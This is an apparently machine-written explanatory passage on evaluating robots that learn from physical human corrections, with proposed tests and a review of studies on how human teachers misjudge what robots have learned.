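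The researcher should list the possible explanations for each correction and build scenes in which they lead to different paths. If a person dragged the arm away from a laptop at the edge of a table, they may have been worried about the laptop or about the edge. To find out which one the robot learned to avoid, the researcher can move the laptop to the middle of the table. The robot will then keep away from that one and pass near the other.

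The next test uses corrections about something the robot can't measure, along with a few accidental bumps. The robot should hardly change its weights, or ask for help. Mehta and Losey's three conditions, in which the robot has all, all but one, or none of the relevant features, are a good model for this test.

The researcher should then teach the robot something false and count the pushes needed to undo it. Suppose a mistaken push lowers a feature by 0.3. With a fixed learning rate of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.15, and one equal push in the opposite direction restores it. With the Kalman filter whose gains were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the weight also falls by 0.15, but the first opposite push restores only 0.10, so the person has to push again. Counting pushes is more informative than asking people how hard the mistake was to undo. Losey and colleagues asked two questions about this, but the answers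 weren't consistent enough to combine, and the answers to neither question differed significantly between the update rules.

The robot should also run every scene with its starting reward, including scenes where that reward was already right. If learning improves the result by 0.4 points in one scene but worsens it by 0.05 in each of nine others, the robot would have done better overall without learning. A test that used only the corrected scene would count learning as a success.

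Finally, the researcher should show the person what the robot learned. For each new scene, the person predicts what the robot will do, then watches its planned path. Wrong predictions can reveal misunderstandings that the researcher would miss by checking only whether the final trip went well. The person may also object to a path that passed every earlier test.

### What people think the robot has learned

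People can misjudge whether a robot is learning at all. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and compared when each robot's model changed with when its teacher could first see a change. In some studies, the robots learned nothing from the session, but scripted movements or gaze made them seem responsive, and people still exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing. Teachers can also fail to notice that a robot is learning steadily until its behavior has changed a lot.

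The review is preliminary and includes no new experiment. It also discusses RLIF among systems that don't learn from the interaction, although RLIF's robots learned from takeovers, so its classifications need some caution. The review supports the claim that visible behavior can mislead teachers, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong about a robot's reward.

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) simulated teachers who knew the robot's learning rule but not its initial beliefs or which features it had. Without feedback from the robot, these teachers greatly overestimated how well it would do, even when it lacked a feature and could never learn the task.

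The researchers then had 87 people teach a virtual robot to sort objects into bins. In some conditions, whenever the person picked an object, the robot moved toward the bin it predicted they would choose, and in one version it moved more slowly when the prediction was less certain. They also tested a real robot that looked at the predicted bin. Across the two studies, they found that such feedback can help people judge what the robot has learned and teach it more accurately. The effects of gaze were stronger when people knew what it meant, and some of those who didn't know thought the robot was only acknowledging them.
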